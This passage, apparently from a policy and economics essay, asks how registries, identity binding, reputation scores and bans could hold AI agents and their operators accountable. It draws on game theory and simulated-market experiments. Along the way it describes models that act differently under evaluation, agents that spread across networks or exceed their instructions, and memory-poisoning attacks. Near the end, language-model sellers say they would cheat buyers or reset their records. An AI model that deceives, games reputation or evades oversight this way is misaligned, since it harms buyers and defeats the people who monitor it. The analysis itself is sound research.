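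The EU's AI Act comes closest to imposing a duty to register agents. Providers of certain high-risk systems must register themselves and their systems in an EU database before putting them on the market. This probably leaves out most agents, and registration records that a system exists without limiting what it does. The EU has postponed the Act's high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in July 2026, so the registration duty may have little effect before then.

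A draft Vietnamese law, submitted to the National Assembly in October 2026, would extend electronic identity to software and make it possible to link each program to its owner or manager. In *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026), the Estonian government announced "AI ID codes" that would let an agent act for a person or company within defined limits. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) propose a new kind of legal entity for agents in *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC*. Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State, which gives the proposal some official weight, but it is not law.

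US Senator Mark Warner has introduced the AI AGENT Act, which The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* describes as a federal framework for consumer-facing AI. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has begun work on identity and authorisation for agents. According to the newsletter AI Frontiers, efforts of this kind are at an early stage, and the infrastructure to identify, track and control today's agents is still missing.

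### Operators who are out of reach

An identifier may lead to an operator who is bankrupt or abroad, or to someone who is not the real operator. Arbel and colleagues raised this problem for thin identity.

An operator with no money left, such as a bankrupt A-corp, can still lose a profitable ticket business, but one who plans to commit one big fraud and disappear has nothing to lose. Compulsory insurance or a bond helps in the second case because somebody has provided the money before the harm occurs, although it covers claims only up to a limit.

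Hadfield proposes regulating foreign companies through their access to the market. She makes the argument about developers of AI models, but it also applies to agents. If buyers in a country may deal only with registered sellers, a foreign seller has to register to reach them, and no court has to seize anything abroad. The rule works less well when buyers do not check registration, and it does not protect victims in countries that lack such a rule.

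Nominees are harder to deal with. A nominee registers an agent in place of the person who really runs it, usually for a fee. The entry looks valid because the nominee exists. Making nominees liable raises the fee, but a nominee with no assets risks little and may still charge little. It may help to bind the agent to a second party with money, such as an insurer, who will want to know who really runs the agent before vouching for it.

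Some agents may have no operator. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites a test by Anthropic's Frontier Red Team in which an openly available model spread to all eight machines on a network in four out of five trials. The researchers had made breaking in trivially easy, so the result is weak evidence about well-defended networks. Still, nobody answers for an agent that spreads this way. Under AULA, registered participants would refuse to sell it computing power or buy its work. It could still use the machines it had broken into and trade with anyone outside the system. Exclusion would limit what the agent could do, but there would be no operator to deter.

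### Harm that no operator foresaw

Arbel and colleagues object that even a solvent, traceable owner may have had no reasonable way to prevent the harm. *Law at the Speed of AI* replies that the law requires only that the kind of harm was foreseeable, not the precise way it came about. Agents have already exceeded their instructions and taken actions that nobody could reverse, and deployers know or ought to know this. An agent's unpredictability is therefore a reason to limit its authority in advance and to keep a way of revoking it, rather than an excuse. The paper also cites a Canadian case in which Air Canada argued unsuccessfully that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

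California is testing how far existing law can hold the company behind an agent responsible. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, the state sued OpenAI in November 2026 after several alleged cyberattacks involving the company's agents and models, including one in July on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards. California did not need a registry to identify OpenAI, but it may have difficulty proving that the company's safeguards were inadequate.

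Strict liability, under which the operator pays even when not at fault, would avoid that difficulty. An operator who cannot foresee a particular fraud can still decide how many agents to run and how much each may spend. A marketplace that closes an operator's account after any proven fraud has much the same effect. *Law at the Speed of AI* treats strict liability as an open question and warns that it would discourage people from using agents at all unless there were a practical way to manage and insure the risk. Operators would also still accept some harm in exchange for agents that work unsupervised. Reducing that harm further would require better models or a sanction that influences the agent itself.

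### Lawful users who need anonymity

Some people have good reasons not to be traceable. A whistleblower might use an agent to send documents to a newspaper, and someone hiding from a violent former partner might use one to find a flat. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that identity binding can endanger people, discourage whistleblowing and stifle new ideas, and that the possibility of exposure may be enough to cause these harms even if nobody uses the records. Criminals can also break into the records. Chan and colleagues conclude that binding may not be appropriate for every use of agents.

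Part of the answer is to reveal less about the people behind agents. An agent could prove that a real person is responsible for it without identifying that person. AULA's registry would not need to show people's names or the content of their contracts. *Law at the Speed of AI* adds that an agent with its own limited credential gives away less about its operator than one that has to use the operator's full login details.

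Concealing the operator's name makes exclusion harder to enforce. If the operator of a banned ticket-selling agent returns with a new agent, the marketplace needs to know that the same person is behind both. An intermediary could confirm this without revealing the name, but it would have to keep a record linking all of that person's agents, and that record would be valuable to a thief or a hostile government.

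How much anonymity the people behind an agent should give up probably depends on what the agent is doing. A seller who takes strangers' money has a weak claim to anonymity, much weaker than that of a person who publishes a complaint. *IDs for AI Systems* would leave services open to agents without IDs, but AULA would refuse unregistered agents wherever its checks apply. If there is an intermediary, much also depends on who may demand a name and on what grounds, a question Chan and colleagues leave for further research.

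## The view that language-model agents cannot support a reputation

A reputation score is useful only if an agent's past behavior under a name helps buyers predict its future behavior under that name. Hu and colleagues argue that language-model agents do not meet this condition. They object to a growing number of designs for agent reputation, such as *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026), which would use an agent's record to decide, for example, how closely to check its changes to a program. In their view, these designs copy a mechanism that works for people because people have bodies.

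### What a reputation needs

Hu and colleagues describe reputation as a loop. A ticket seller delivers the tickets or fails to. Buyers and the marketplace judge what the seller did, reward or punish it, and add the result to its record. The next buyer reads the record, decides how much to trust the seller, and buys or goes elsewhere. Any new sale adds to the record.

Reputation keeps sellers honest only if enough people know their records. Hu and colleagues cite a result by Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund that helping strangers for the sake of one's own reputation can last only if q > c/b, where q is the probability of knowing the other party's reputation, c is what the helper gives up and b is what the recipient gains. If the helper gives up 2 units and the recipient gains 10, people must know the reputation of more than one in five of those they meet.

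Hu and colleagues list eight preconditions for the loop. The party behind the name must remain the same party (persistent identity), behave much as it did before (behavioural continuity), deal with others repeatedly (iteration) and find a new identity expensive (costly identity). Others must see or hear about what it did (observability), and both sides must remember it (memory). The party must also experience a bad reputation as a penalty (sanction sensitivity), and others must learn from what happened to it (social learning).

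In humans, all eight depend on having a body. A person keeps the same face, remembers being shunned, dislikes it and cannot easily become someone else. Hu and colleagues compare language-model agents to people with dissociative identity disorder, who have two or more distinct personality states and gaps in memory between them. Courts have never settled whether to judge each state separately, treat the states as symptoms or hold the whole person responsible. Hu and colleagues consider agents a harder case because they do not even have a shared body.

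### Four features of language-model agents

An operator can replace an agent's parts, and one name may conceal a team of agents running on different models. Hu and colleagues distinguish the container, such as a web address or a registered name, from the configuration that runs inside it. Identifiers attach to the container, but the configuration determines the behaviour. Chan and colleagues compared agent identifiers to aircraft tail numbers, but Hu and colleagues reply that inspectors can examine an airframe and must re-certify it after modifications, whereas an operator can change an agent silently. Silent changes break persistent identity. They also weaken continuity and iteration, because a buyer who returns to the same name may meet a different agent.

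An agent's persona can also be switched, because a language model can play many characters and its instructions largely determine which one appears. In one study that Hu and colleagues cite, telling a model to adopt a particular persona made its output up to six times as toxic. In another, therapy-style and philosophical conversations made models drift from their trained persona about seven times as fast. Some models have also behaved well under evaluation and differently elsewhere. That breaks behavioural continuity and makes observability less useful, because the conduct people see may not be typical.

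A language model's weights, the numbers set during training, stay fixed while the model is in use, so an agent does not learn from a ban as a person would. It can keep notes in an external store, but this memory is detachable, so its operator can wipe it and attackers can add to it. One attack used only ordinary queries to plant false memories, with a success rate of 98.2 per cent. Hu and colleagues conclude that detachable memory breaks three preconditions for reputation: memory, sensitivity to sanctions, and social learning, which fails because agents do not find out what happened to other agents.

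Copying an agent costs almost nothing, so an operator can replace a banned instance with an identical one in seconds. This removes the expense of starting over under a new identity and raises a problem economists have long studied, that people can escape a bad reputation by taking a new name. Copying can also exploit a good reputation. Someone can query a trusted agent many times, train an imitation on its answers, alter the imitation and profit from the resemblance.

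Hu and colleagues think a score can be worse than no score under these conditions. An agent could complete thousands of small, honest sales in a few hours and then use its rating to steal one large payment. Buyers give highly rated agents more important work, so a misleading rating increases the damage. A score may also draw attention away from the operator, whom a regulator could have held responsible.

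### The same name on a different model

Suppose a ticket-selling agent has failed to deliver on 20 of its 1,000 sales, a failure rate of 2 per cent. Its operator then switches to a cheaper model that fails 10 per cent of the time, but the agent keeps its name and score. After 100 sales with the new model, the record shows 30 failures in 1,100 sales, or 2.7 per cent. After 600, it shows 5 per cent, half the new model's rate. By then 60 buyers have gone without tickets, compared with 12 if the operator had kept the old model.

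The score is out of date, but it still changes with new sales, and the marketplace can make it change faster. If the marketplace counts only the latest 100 sales, the old model disappears from the record after 100 sales, about ten of them failures. The marketplace could also discard the old evidence as soon as the model changes. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) proposes doing this at every change of version and then validating the agent again.

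A reset gives operators a reason to delay or hide improvements, because an operator loses the benefit of 1,000 sales even if its new model fails only 1 per cent of the time. The marketplace also has to find out that the model has changed. Even an honest operator may not know this, because model suppliers update their models without notice.

### Constraining agents beforehand

Hu and colleagues would rather limit and monitor agents while they act than rate them afterwards, and they propose three mechanisms for this. Configuration binding uses cryptography to tie an agent's identity to its model, instructions, tools and memory, so that changing any of these triggers a new evaluation and resets the reputation. Real-time monitoring compares what the agent does with what its operator declared it would do. Automated intervention restricts or stops the agent when its behavior departs from that declaration.

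A marketplace could apply the same idea to the ticket seller by holding each buyer's money until the venue confirms the ticket. The seller could not get paid without delivering a valid ticket, so its past, its persona and its feelings about being banned would matter much less.

Such constraints work only where somebody can specify in advance what the agent must do and check that it did it. A venue can confirm a ticket, but a program cannot so easily confirm that a translation reads well or that a negotiator pressed hard for a better price. Bar-Isaac and Tadelis (2008), in *Seller Reputation*, point out that reputation matters most when a contract that depends on the outcome is impossible or very costly to write. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) makes the same point about markets for AI agents. Constraints and reputation therefore suit different kinds of misconduct, and a marketplace that holds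 payments may still want reviews.

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their alternative is unfinished. The hardest question may be which changes to an agent should reset its record. An agent that stores a note after every sale changes its memory each time, so if every change counted, it would never earn a reputation. If only a change of model counted, the operator could alter the agent's behaviour through its instructions and keep the record. Hu and colleagues also expect an arms race between monitors and agents that imitate approved behaviour.

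### Is the problem structural?

Hu and colleagues claim that reputation is "structurally inapplicable" to language-model agents. Configuration binding is hard to reconcile with that claim, because there would be nothing to reset if the agent had not earned a meaningful reputation under its previous configuration. They say that RepuNet, a reputation system for groups of language-model agents, succeeds because its agents have persistent identities and stable configurations and face no attackers. But a marketplace can try to create those conditions by requiring operators to declare changes, testing agents itself and charging for new accounts. Hu and colleagues accept that large deposits could make fake identities unprofitable, but they call that economic regulation, not reputation.

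The mathematical arguments for this view are also weaker than they seem. One is a theorem by Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman that no useful reputation system can resist fake identities if it is symmetric, meaning that scores depend only on the pattern of dealings and not on who the parties are. But Cheng and Friedman also found asymmetric systems that do resist them, under one definition, as Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) note in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*. In one such system, each participant scores others from its own position in the network, and no fake identity can score higher than the attacker who created it. Many fakes together can still take far more than the attacker put in, so the problem remains serious.

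The other theorem shows that if a model has any chance of behaving in a certain way, some prompt will bring the behaviour out. This is a good reason to fear that attackers could hijack a highly rated agent. But a failure rate under ordinary use is still meaningful, because buyers can use a score without a guarantee that the seller will never cheat.

Hu and colleagues answer several other objections. Better training may make a persona steadier, but operators could still swap an agent's parts and copy it. Models that kept learning would remember sanctions, but their behaviour would keep changing, so past conduct would predict less. Human identity is fluid too, but nobody can copy a person, reset them or secretly put someone else behind their name. Their reply about learning is the least convincing, since people never stop learning and still have reputations. Learning undermines a reputation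 only if behaviour changes faster than the record can be updated.

Proponents of this view accept that today's operators can bear consequences. But they expect that as agents delegate to other agents, the human at the end of the chain will take the blame without having had control, and that some agents will eventually have no human operator. They cite experimental agents that breed, evolve and control their own cryptocurrency wallets. The experiment shows that such agents can exist, but it is weak evidence that they will become common.

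Hu and colleagues make a good case that, by default, an agent's reputation score means little on an open network where operators can change anything about the agent unseen. But they do not rule out that a marketplace could make the score more informative.

### Names that outlive their owners

Firms are a more basic difficulty for the argument, because they keep their reputations while replacing their staff, managers and owners. Hu and colleagues reply that a corporate reputation ultimately depends on human bodies, because shareholders lose wealth, executives face prosecution and employees lose their jobs. That may be true, but it also means that one party can have the reputation while others have the bodies. The economics of firm names explains how this is possible.

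Bar-Isaac and Tadelis distinguish a reputation for a fixed trait, such as a chef's talent, from a reputation for a choice, such as whether the chef buys fresh ingredients. Replacing an agent's underlying model undermines a reputation for a trait, because the new model may lack that trait. A reputation for a choice can survive the replacement if whoever now controls the agent's name has the same reason to choose well.

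The economist David Kreps developed this idea in *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory* (1990). Itoh (2016), in *A Retrospective*, explains that Kreps's firm is an intangible name in which a succession of short-lived decision-makers each have a stake. A wiki summary, *Kreps (1990)* (2016), gives a numerical example. A buyer either trusts a seller or refuses to deal. If the buyer trusts the seller, both earn 1 when the seller is honest, but the seller earns 2 and the buyer loses 1 when the seller cheats. Each seller trades only once, so without a name every seller would cheat and no buyer would deal.

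Now suppose each seller buys a name before trading and can resell it afterwards at the same price, provided nobody has ever cheated under it. An honest seller gets the price back and keeps the 1 it earned, while a cheat earns 2 but is left with a worthless name. Honesty is more profitable if the price exceeds 1, the extra gain from cheating. Buyers can then keep trusting the name even though a different person decides whether to cheat each time.

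For an AI agent, the operator that owns the name and chooses the model takes the seller's place. In the earlier example, an agent earned 10 per period and its future income was worth 190. An operator about to leave the business would normally lose nothing from a ban. If it can sell the name for 190, it has as much to lose as an operator that means to stay forever. This incentive doesn't depend on the model remembering anything or minding a ban.

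This reply works for agents only under several conditions. The name has to be worth more than the gain from abusing it, and this condition is harder to meet when an agent works fast. If each fraud brings in 1, an agent that can defraud 1,000 buyers before the first complaint appears gains far more than the 190 its name is worth. Buyers must be able to connect the fraud to the name before the operator sells it, and a fresh name must not be nearly as good as an old one. Buyers also have to expect the name to be a sign of good conduct. Hakenes and Peitz (2006) point out in *Observable Reputation Trading* that Kreps's model has other equilibria in which the name is worthless.

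The operator must also be able to sell the name. In Kreps's model, a short-lived seller's only reason to be honest is that it can later sell its good name. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* suggested non-transferable identities, which would remove that reason.

But a market in names lets bad sellers buy good names. Tadelis (1999), in *What's in a Name?*, modelled sellers who differ in quality and customers who cannot tell when a name has been sold. Names still have value, but there is no equilibrium in which only good sellers buy the good names. Hakenes and Peitz explain that a bad newcomer has to buy a reputation, while a good one can build its own. Filipovich (2000) found that trade in names need not improve the outcome for buyers and can make it worse.

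A market for names may work better when customers can see that a name has changed owners. Deb (2012), in *Observability and Sorting in a Market for Names*, found that names can still keep their value in this case, and that competent firms can set themselves apart. Hakenes and Peitz give the example of a doctor's practice being sold. Patients know that a new doctor has arrived and find out after one treatment whether the doctor is good. A bad doctor soon loses the most profitable patients, so good doctors will pay more for a practice that has many such patients.

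A marketplace for agents could therefore announce changes of owner or model without necessarily destroying the value of the name. But the doctor example depends on patients who come back. Someone who buys concert tickets once a year does little to discipline a new operator, so reviews would have to reach the next buyer quickly.

### Does a sanction have to hurt?

Hu and colleagues write that "exclusion must hurt" and cite brain-imaging research in which social exclusion activated a region also involved in physical pain. This may explain why exclusion works on people, but it doesn't show that only pain can make it work. As Arbel and colleagues argued, an agent can take a penalty into account when planning without suffering from it, and the deterrence condition doesn't include suffering.

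Suffering matters more for other purposes of punishment, such as retribution. If retribution requires an offender who can suffer, it may well be impossible to exact it on current agents. Hu and colleagues cite a survey of 3,559 people who wanted to punish AI systems but believed that this would achieve neither retribution nor deterrence. On deterrence, the survey is evidence of public opinion, not of how agents respond to punishment.

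Supporters of this view argue against deterrence on the grounds that fixed weights prevent an agent from carrying a fear of punishment from one session to the next. But an expectation of punishment does not have to come from experience, just as a driver can slow down for a speed camera without ever having paid a fine. An instance can get the same kind of information by reading the marketplace's rules and its own score at the start of a task, and experiments can test whether it acts on that information.

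An operator can also give a sanction a lasting effect even if the agent forgets it. Hu and colleagues imagine a "virtual jail", in which an agent learns from its context that it has been punished, expresses remorse and forgets everything at the next reset. But if the operator responds to a ban by rewriting the agent's standing instructions, every later instance starts with the correction. Hu and colleagues would call this a technical repair, not moral growth, but it protects the next buyer just as well. An agent without an operator has nobody to make the repair, so a ban can improve its conduct only if the prospect of exclusion changes the agent's choices.

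## When losing future dealings matters to an agent's objectives

The prospect of a ban changes an agent's choices only if the agent's goal depends on what happens after the ban. Economists who study human traders can usually take this for granted, because most traders want money and expect to go on wanting it. Some AI agents may also have a long future to protect, but others will finish their work before any ban takes effect, and some may have goals that other agents can pursue without them.

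### Why repeated dealing can keep traders honest

The general result about repeated dealings is the folk theorem. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) gives a short proof. The theorem applies to players who deal with one another repeatedly, with no last round. Each player has a floor, the lowest payoff the others can hold it to when it responds as well as it can. For a ticket seller, the floor is roughly what it can earn once every buyer refuses it. If the players are patient enough, they can sustain any feasible arrangement that gives each of them more than its floor. They keep to the arrangement until one of them breaks it, then hold that player to its floor forever. That player gains once but loses in every later period, and for a patient player those losses outweigh the gain.

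In one of Fudenberg and Maskin's examples, nobody cooperates if the discount factor is below one half. Cooperation becomes possible at one half, but it is never guaranteed, because a market in which everybody expects cheating, and therefore cheats, is also stable.

The other players also need a reason to carry out the punishment. In a simple version by the economist James Friedman, they respond to a breach by acting as they would if they met only once. Buyers who expect a banned seller to cheat will refuse to deal with it out of self-interest, so nobody has to force them. In other versions, the punishment ends once it has wiped out the gain from the breach. In the earlier example, where the agent lost an average of 95 from a permanent ban, a ban of 20 periods is enough to deter a fraud worth 60.

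### When the last round is known

Suppose a seller and a buyer know that they will deal exactly ten times. In the tenth deal the seller has no future sales to lose, so it will cheat, and the buyer, expecting this, will refuse to buy. Honesty in the ninth deal therefore cannot win the seller a tenth sale, so the seller will cheat in the ninth as well. The same reasoning applies to every earlier deal, back to the first.

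*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) describes how cooperation unravels in a repeated game between two players. Each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. If the number of rounds is known, however large, two rational players who are sure of each other's motives cheat in every round.

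Uncertainty about when dealings will end can prevent the unravelling. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that even a very small departure from shared knowledge of the number of rounds makes cooperation possible. But an uncertain future is still worth less than a secure one. If there is a 10 per cent chance after each period that the operator shuts the agent down for unrelated reasons, the agent's effective discount factor falls from 0.95 to 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. A permanent ban then costs it only 29.5 on average, so a fraud worth 60 is profitable. The ban would deter that fraud only if the risk of shutdown stayed below about 2.8 per cent per period, which means an average life of more than about 35 periods. Announcing a retirement date for the agent makes matters worse, because the agent and its buyers can then reason back from a known last round.

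### How doubt about a player restores cooperation

In experiments, people often cooperate for much of a game even when they know which round is the last. Kreps and colleagues showed that a small doubt about how a player will behave can make this rational. Suppose an agent can choose whichever moves benefit it most, but its partner thinks there is a small chance that it can only play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating at first and then copying the partner's previous move. If the agent cheats a partner who has just cooperated, the partner learns that it is not a tit-for-tat player, and both cheat from then on. While many rounds remain, the agent therefore does better by imitating tit-for-tat.

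The number of rounds in which anybody cheats then has an upper limit that depends on the payoffs and the strength of the doubt, but not on the length of the game. Suppose each player earns 1 when both cooperate and nothing when both cheat, while a player who cheats a cooperating partner earns 1.5 and the partner loses 1. If the partner initially puts the chance of facing a tit-for-tat player at 10 per cent, the calculating agent is certain to imitate one as long as more than 72 rounds remain. At 1 per cent, the threshold is 702 rounds. Kreps and colleagues note that their limits are loose, so cheating may well start later.

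Cooperation can survive even if the partner knows that the agent is calculating, provided the agent is not sure that the partner knows. The agent keeps acting as if it were not calculating, and the partner plays along because it profits too. Other kinds of doubt are less effective at sustaining cooperation. If the only doubt is whether one player enjoys mutual cooperation, and everybody knows that the other would gain by cheating, both cheat throughout. When each player has this doubt about the other, cooperation becomes possible but not certain.

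*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Andreoni and Miller, 1993) tested the theory on people by varying whether subjects could build a reputation and how likely they thought they were to meet an irrational or altruistic opponent. The subjects' responses strongly supported the theory's prediction.

Buyers may have good reason to be unsure about an AI agent's honesty. Developers try to train models to be honest, but a buyer cannot easily tell an agent that will always deliver from one that delivers only while it benefits from doing so. This uncertainty gives a calculating agent a reason to keep delivering, so that buyers continue to think it may be honest. An agent with many copies has more to lose, because one copy's fraud may convince buyers that every copy they recognise as the same model is dishonest. These incentives do not restrain an agent in its last deal,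 because it no longer gains anything from appearing honest.

### The price of good standing

The prospect of a long future in a market gives a seller no reason to be honest if it could earn as much elsewhere. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, imagine a market in which no court enforces promises about quality, but all buyers soon hear of any fraud and stop buying from the cheat. Under ordinary competition, sellers in this market still cheat, because the price falls to the cost of production and they have no profits to lose when customers leave. They stay honest only if the price is far enough above cost that the discounted profits on future sales exceed the one-time gain from cheating. Klein and Leffler compare this premium to "protection money" paid by consumers. In the running example, deterring a fraud worth 60 requires that the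 agent earn at least 6.3 more per period in good standing than it could after a ban.

Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, derives a similar premium for markets where buyers cannot observe quality before they buy. In this model, the premium repays sellers for what they invested in their reputations.

High profits attract newcomers, who would normally push the price down. Klein and Leffler argue that well-informed buyers prevent this, because they expect a seller to cheat if its price is too low to make honesty more profitable than cheating. Newcomers compete instead by spending money on things that are worthless without the firm's name, such as a logo or an expensive sign. This spending absorbs the extra profit but still deters cheating, because a seller that cheats loses what it spent.

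Such a premium may be hard to sustain in markets for AI agents. Many operators can offer nearly the same service with the same model, and buyers who tell their own agents to find the cheapest seller will not treat a low price as a warning. *Tempting the Agent* points out that a good record also brings an agent more business and therefore more money to steal. A good record thus increases the temptation to steal along with what the agent stands to lose.

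A bigger problem is that software can make many sales before news of its cheating spreads. A higher price also makes each fraudulent sale more profitable, so raising it helps only if a cheat cannot expand its sales too far in that time. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, Klein and Leffler allow for an increase of up to 20 times the honest volume, which brings the total to 21 times. They thought larger increases were exceptional, because most goods become very expensive to produce in such quantities. But an agent that sells non-existent tickets has almost no production costs. If it can reach more than 21 times its usual number of buyers before the first complaint appears, no price may be high enough to keep it honest.

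### Sellers who are about to leave eBay

Cabral and Hortaçsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, studied the histories of eBay sellers. When a seller first received negative feedback, its weekly sales went from growing by 5 per cent to shrinking by 8 per cent, so a clean record was worth money. Sellers with worse reputations were more likely to leave, and sellers received more negative feedback just before leaving than their lifetime average.

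This is what one would expect if sellers cheat because they know they are about to leave and have little left to lose. But complaints, deserved or not, may also reduce sales and drive sellers out, and illness or money trouble could cause both the bad service and the exit. The pattern therefore does not establish how much of the misconduct was deliberate.

Later complaints also arrived 25 per cent faster than the first one. In the model in an earlier version of Cabral and Hortaçsu's paper, a seller makes less effort after its reputation falls. This might happen because a mild sanction can weaken the threat of a severe one. In the running example, if a bad review cuts the agent's income from 10 per period to 6, a later ban costs it 57 on average instead of 95, so a fraud worth 60 becomes profitable.

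### What a ban costs different agents

Klein and Leffler assume that managers want wealth and don't value honesty for its own sake. An AI agent may be built to want something else, and the same ban would then do it a different amount of harm. Suppose several agents could each commit a fraud that advances their goals by 60. Each has a discount factor of 0.95, makes progress worth 10 per period while in good standing, and faces a 50 per cent chance of a permanent ban if it cheats.

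| Agent | What the ban takes from its goal | Expected loss | Does the ban deter the fraud? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-lived profit-seeker | 10 per period, indefinitely | 95 | Yes |
| Profit-seeker with three periods left | 10 per period, for three periods | 13.5 | No |
| Agent with a single task, now ending | Nothing | 0 | No |
| Agent whose goal other copies can serve at 90 per cent, if the ban covers only one copy | 1 per period, indefinitely | 9.5 | No |
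| The same agent, if the ban covers every copy | 10 per period, indefinitely | 95 | Yes |

The 13.5 includes only honest income. If the agent could commit a similar fraud in each of its three remaining periods, and buyers did not know it was about to leave, a ban would cost it those gains too. Its expected loss would rise to about 56.5, still less than 60. With four periods left, the loss would be just over 60, so the agent would deal honestly for one more period and then start cheating. Buyers could not predict from its good conduct in that period what it would do next.

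An agent with a single task loses nothing if it is banned after finishing, however certain or severe the ban. But one task can require many purchases. An agent organising a concert tour may need the same marketplace for twenty more purchases, and a ban halfway through would prevent it from arranging the rest of the tour. The threat of exclusion can therefore influence this agent early in its work but not at the end.

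### Goals that other copies can serve

Suppose an operator runs many copies of a ticket-selling agent, and each copy's goal is to get the operator's tickets sold. One copy cheats and the marketplace bans it. Most of its buyers go to the other copies, which make nine-tenths of the sales it would have made. The banned copy loses all its own sales, but the operator loses only a tenth of them, or 1 per period. Measured by the copy's goal, the expected loss is therefore 0.5 × 0.95 × 1/0.05 = 9.5.

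This happens even if the copy does not care about the other copies, as long as its goal specifies a result but not who must achieve it. A copy that cared only about its own sales would lose the full 95.

How much the other copies can take over depends on their spare capacity and on whether buyers switch to them or to a competitor. To deter a fraud worth 60, the ban has to remove at least 63 per cent of the future progress towards the goal, so the other copies must replace no more than 37 per cent. The calculation also assumes those copies stay in business. Copies that reason alike may all decide to cheat given the same opportunity, and the marketplace may then ban many of them at once. A copy that took this into account would expect to lose more than 9.5.

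A shared goal can also give a short-lived copy a reason to avoid a broad ban. A copy that will stop running in an hour has no future sales of its own to lose, but if it also wants the operator's tickets to sell next month, a ban that closes the operator's account would still set back its goal.

### Three routes from a sanction to better conduct

An agent can change its conduct because it foresees a ban or remembers one. Its operator can also retrain or replace it after a ban.

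Foresight is the only one of these routes that can stop an agent's first fraud without anyone intervening beforehand. The agent needs no experience of a ban, but it has to know the rule when it decides. All the losses in the table assume this route, so they give no information about an agent that never considers the consequences.

An agent that doesn't plan ahead may still learn from experience if it can store what happened. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated marketplace whose language-model sellers work this way. After each round, the simulation adds a seller's profit, sales and changes in reputation to a memory that the seller uses in later decisions. Buyers' ratings can take several rounds to appear, so a seller may see the profit from a false description well before the damage to its reputation, and could wrongly learn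 that false descriptions are worthwhile.

A sanction that works through an agent's memory also requires the agent to get another chance. A permanent ban from the only marketplace it uses leaves the agent nowhere to apply what it learned, unless other copies can read its memory. Temporary bans are therefore better suited to teaching the agent, though it may still learn to hide its frauds instead of giving them up.

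A ban can work through the operator even if the agent neither plans nor remembers, and this is the only one of the three routes that can work for an agent whose single task is ending. The operator must lose enough from the ban to have a reason to correct the agent, and must correct the right behavior. Arbel and colleagues compare training by reward and penalty to house-training a puppy, which may learn to spare the living room but still soil the bedroom. Likewise, an agent retrained after a fraud with concert tickets might deliver concert tickets from then on but still cheat buyers of train tickets.

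The operator's objective also matters. If the operator rewards the agent for profit minus losses from bans, training will favour fraud wherever fraud is profitable on average. The deterrence condition then depends on the operator's future dealings rather than the agent's. An operator that penalises every fraud it finds in testing, including those a marketplace would have missed, can get better conduct than the threat of exclusion alone would produce.

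Replacement leaves the old agent's goals as they were, and helps only if the operator chooses a better agent.

### What one would need to know about an agent

Estimating how far a ban would set back a particular agent's objectives requires knowing how long the agent expects to continue, how it weighs later results against present ones, and how much of its goal others could achieve without it. The operator's description of the agent may not settle any of this, because an agent instructed to maximise long-term profit may in practice attend only to the current sale. The estimate also depends on what the agent can find out about the rules, what it keeps in memory after a sanction, and whether someone who stands to lose from the sanction can change the agent.

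A tester could check whether future dealings matter to an agent by offering it the same fraud, punishable by a ban from the marketplace, with fifty trading periods left and with one. If the agent cheats only in the second case, future dealings probably matter to it. If it cheats in both, it may be ignoring the future, or the ban may not hinder its goal enough to deter it. If it is honest in both, the tester could remove any chance of detection to see whether it stays honest without a threat. Changing whether the ban covers one copy of the agent or all of them would test whether it cares which copy achieves its goal. Erasing its memory between trials would show whether its behavior comes from foresight or from what it learned in earlier trials.

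A marketplace usually has much less information than this. A thousand honest sales could come from an agent that values future dealings, from one that would never cheat, or from one that has not yet handled a payment large enough to be worth stealing.

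## What experiments show about language-model agents under threat of exclusion

In four experiments from 2025 and 2026, language-model agents in simulated markets or games could lose a good rating, a deposit, some tokens or a partner's cooperation if they behaved badly. These are smaller losses of the kind that exclusion would bring, but none of the experiments used an outright ban. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not hold for the leading systems of late 2026.

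### Ratings and forfeitable deposits

TruthMarketTwin, a simulated marketplace built by Lei and colleagues, has ten sellers and ten buyers, all played by GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. Each condition has five runs of ten rounds. Sellers choose whether to make high- or low-quality goods and how to describe them, but prices are fixed. A high-quality item costs $4 to make, sells for $8 and is worth $12 to the buyer. A low-quality item costs $2, sells for $3 and is worth $4. Selling a high-quality item honestly earns the seller $4. Selling a low-quality item as high-quality earns $6, and the buyer loses $4. Buyers discover the true quality after paying and can leave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which other buyers see after a delay.

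The sellers' prompt stated that their sole objective was to maximise profit and that a higher rating might attract more buyers. Ratings made no difference to sales, because the buyers had enough money to buy every item on offer and did so. A seller that cheated on every item could have made $54 a round, compared with $16 from selling high-quality goods honestly. Yet GPT-4o sold an average of only 45.8 falsely described items per run, or 13 per cent of all sales. It may have been protecting a rating that it took to be valuable, or it may have been inclined to honesty anyway. The experiment had no market without ratings, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations. The amount of cheating is also uncertain, because elsewhere in the paper Lei and colleagues report 131.6 falsely described items per run in the ratings-only market, or 26 per cent of listings, and do not explain the difference.

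Lei and colleagues also interviewed every seller in every round, outside the game and without storing the answers in the seller's memory. Each question described a weakness of rating systems and offered an honest and a dishonest response. When asked to imagine that the market was about to close and their ratings would disappear, sellers always chose to sell low-quality goods. In 63 per cent of answers, sellers said they would wipe their record and start again if they had many bad reviews. In 43 per cent, they said they would sell low-quality goods at the start, while they were still unknown to buyers. Only 23 per cent favoured cutting prices to build a reputation quickly, and 16 per cent favoured cheating during the delay before ratings appeared.

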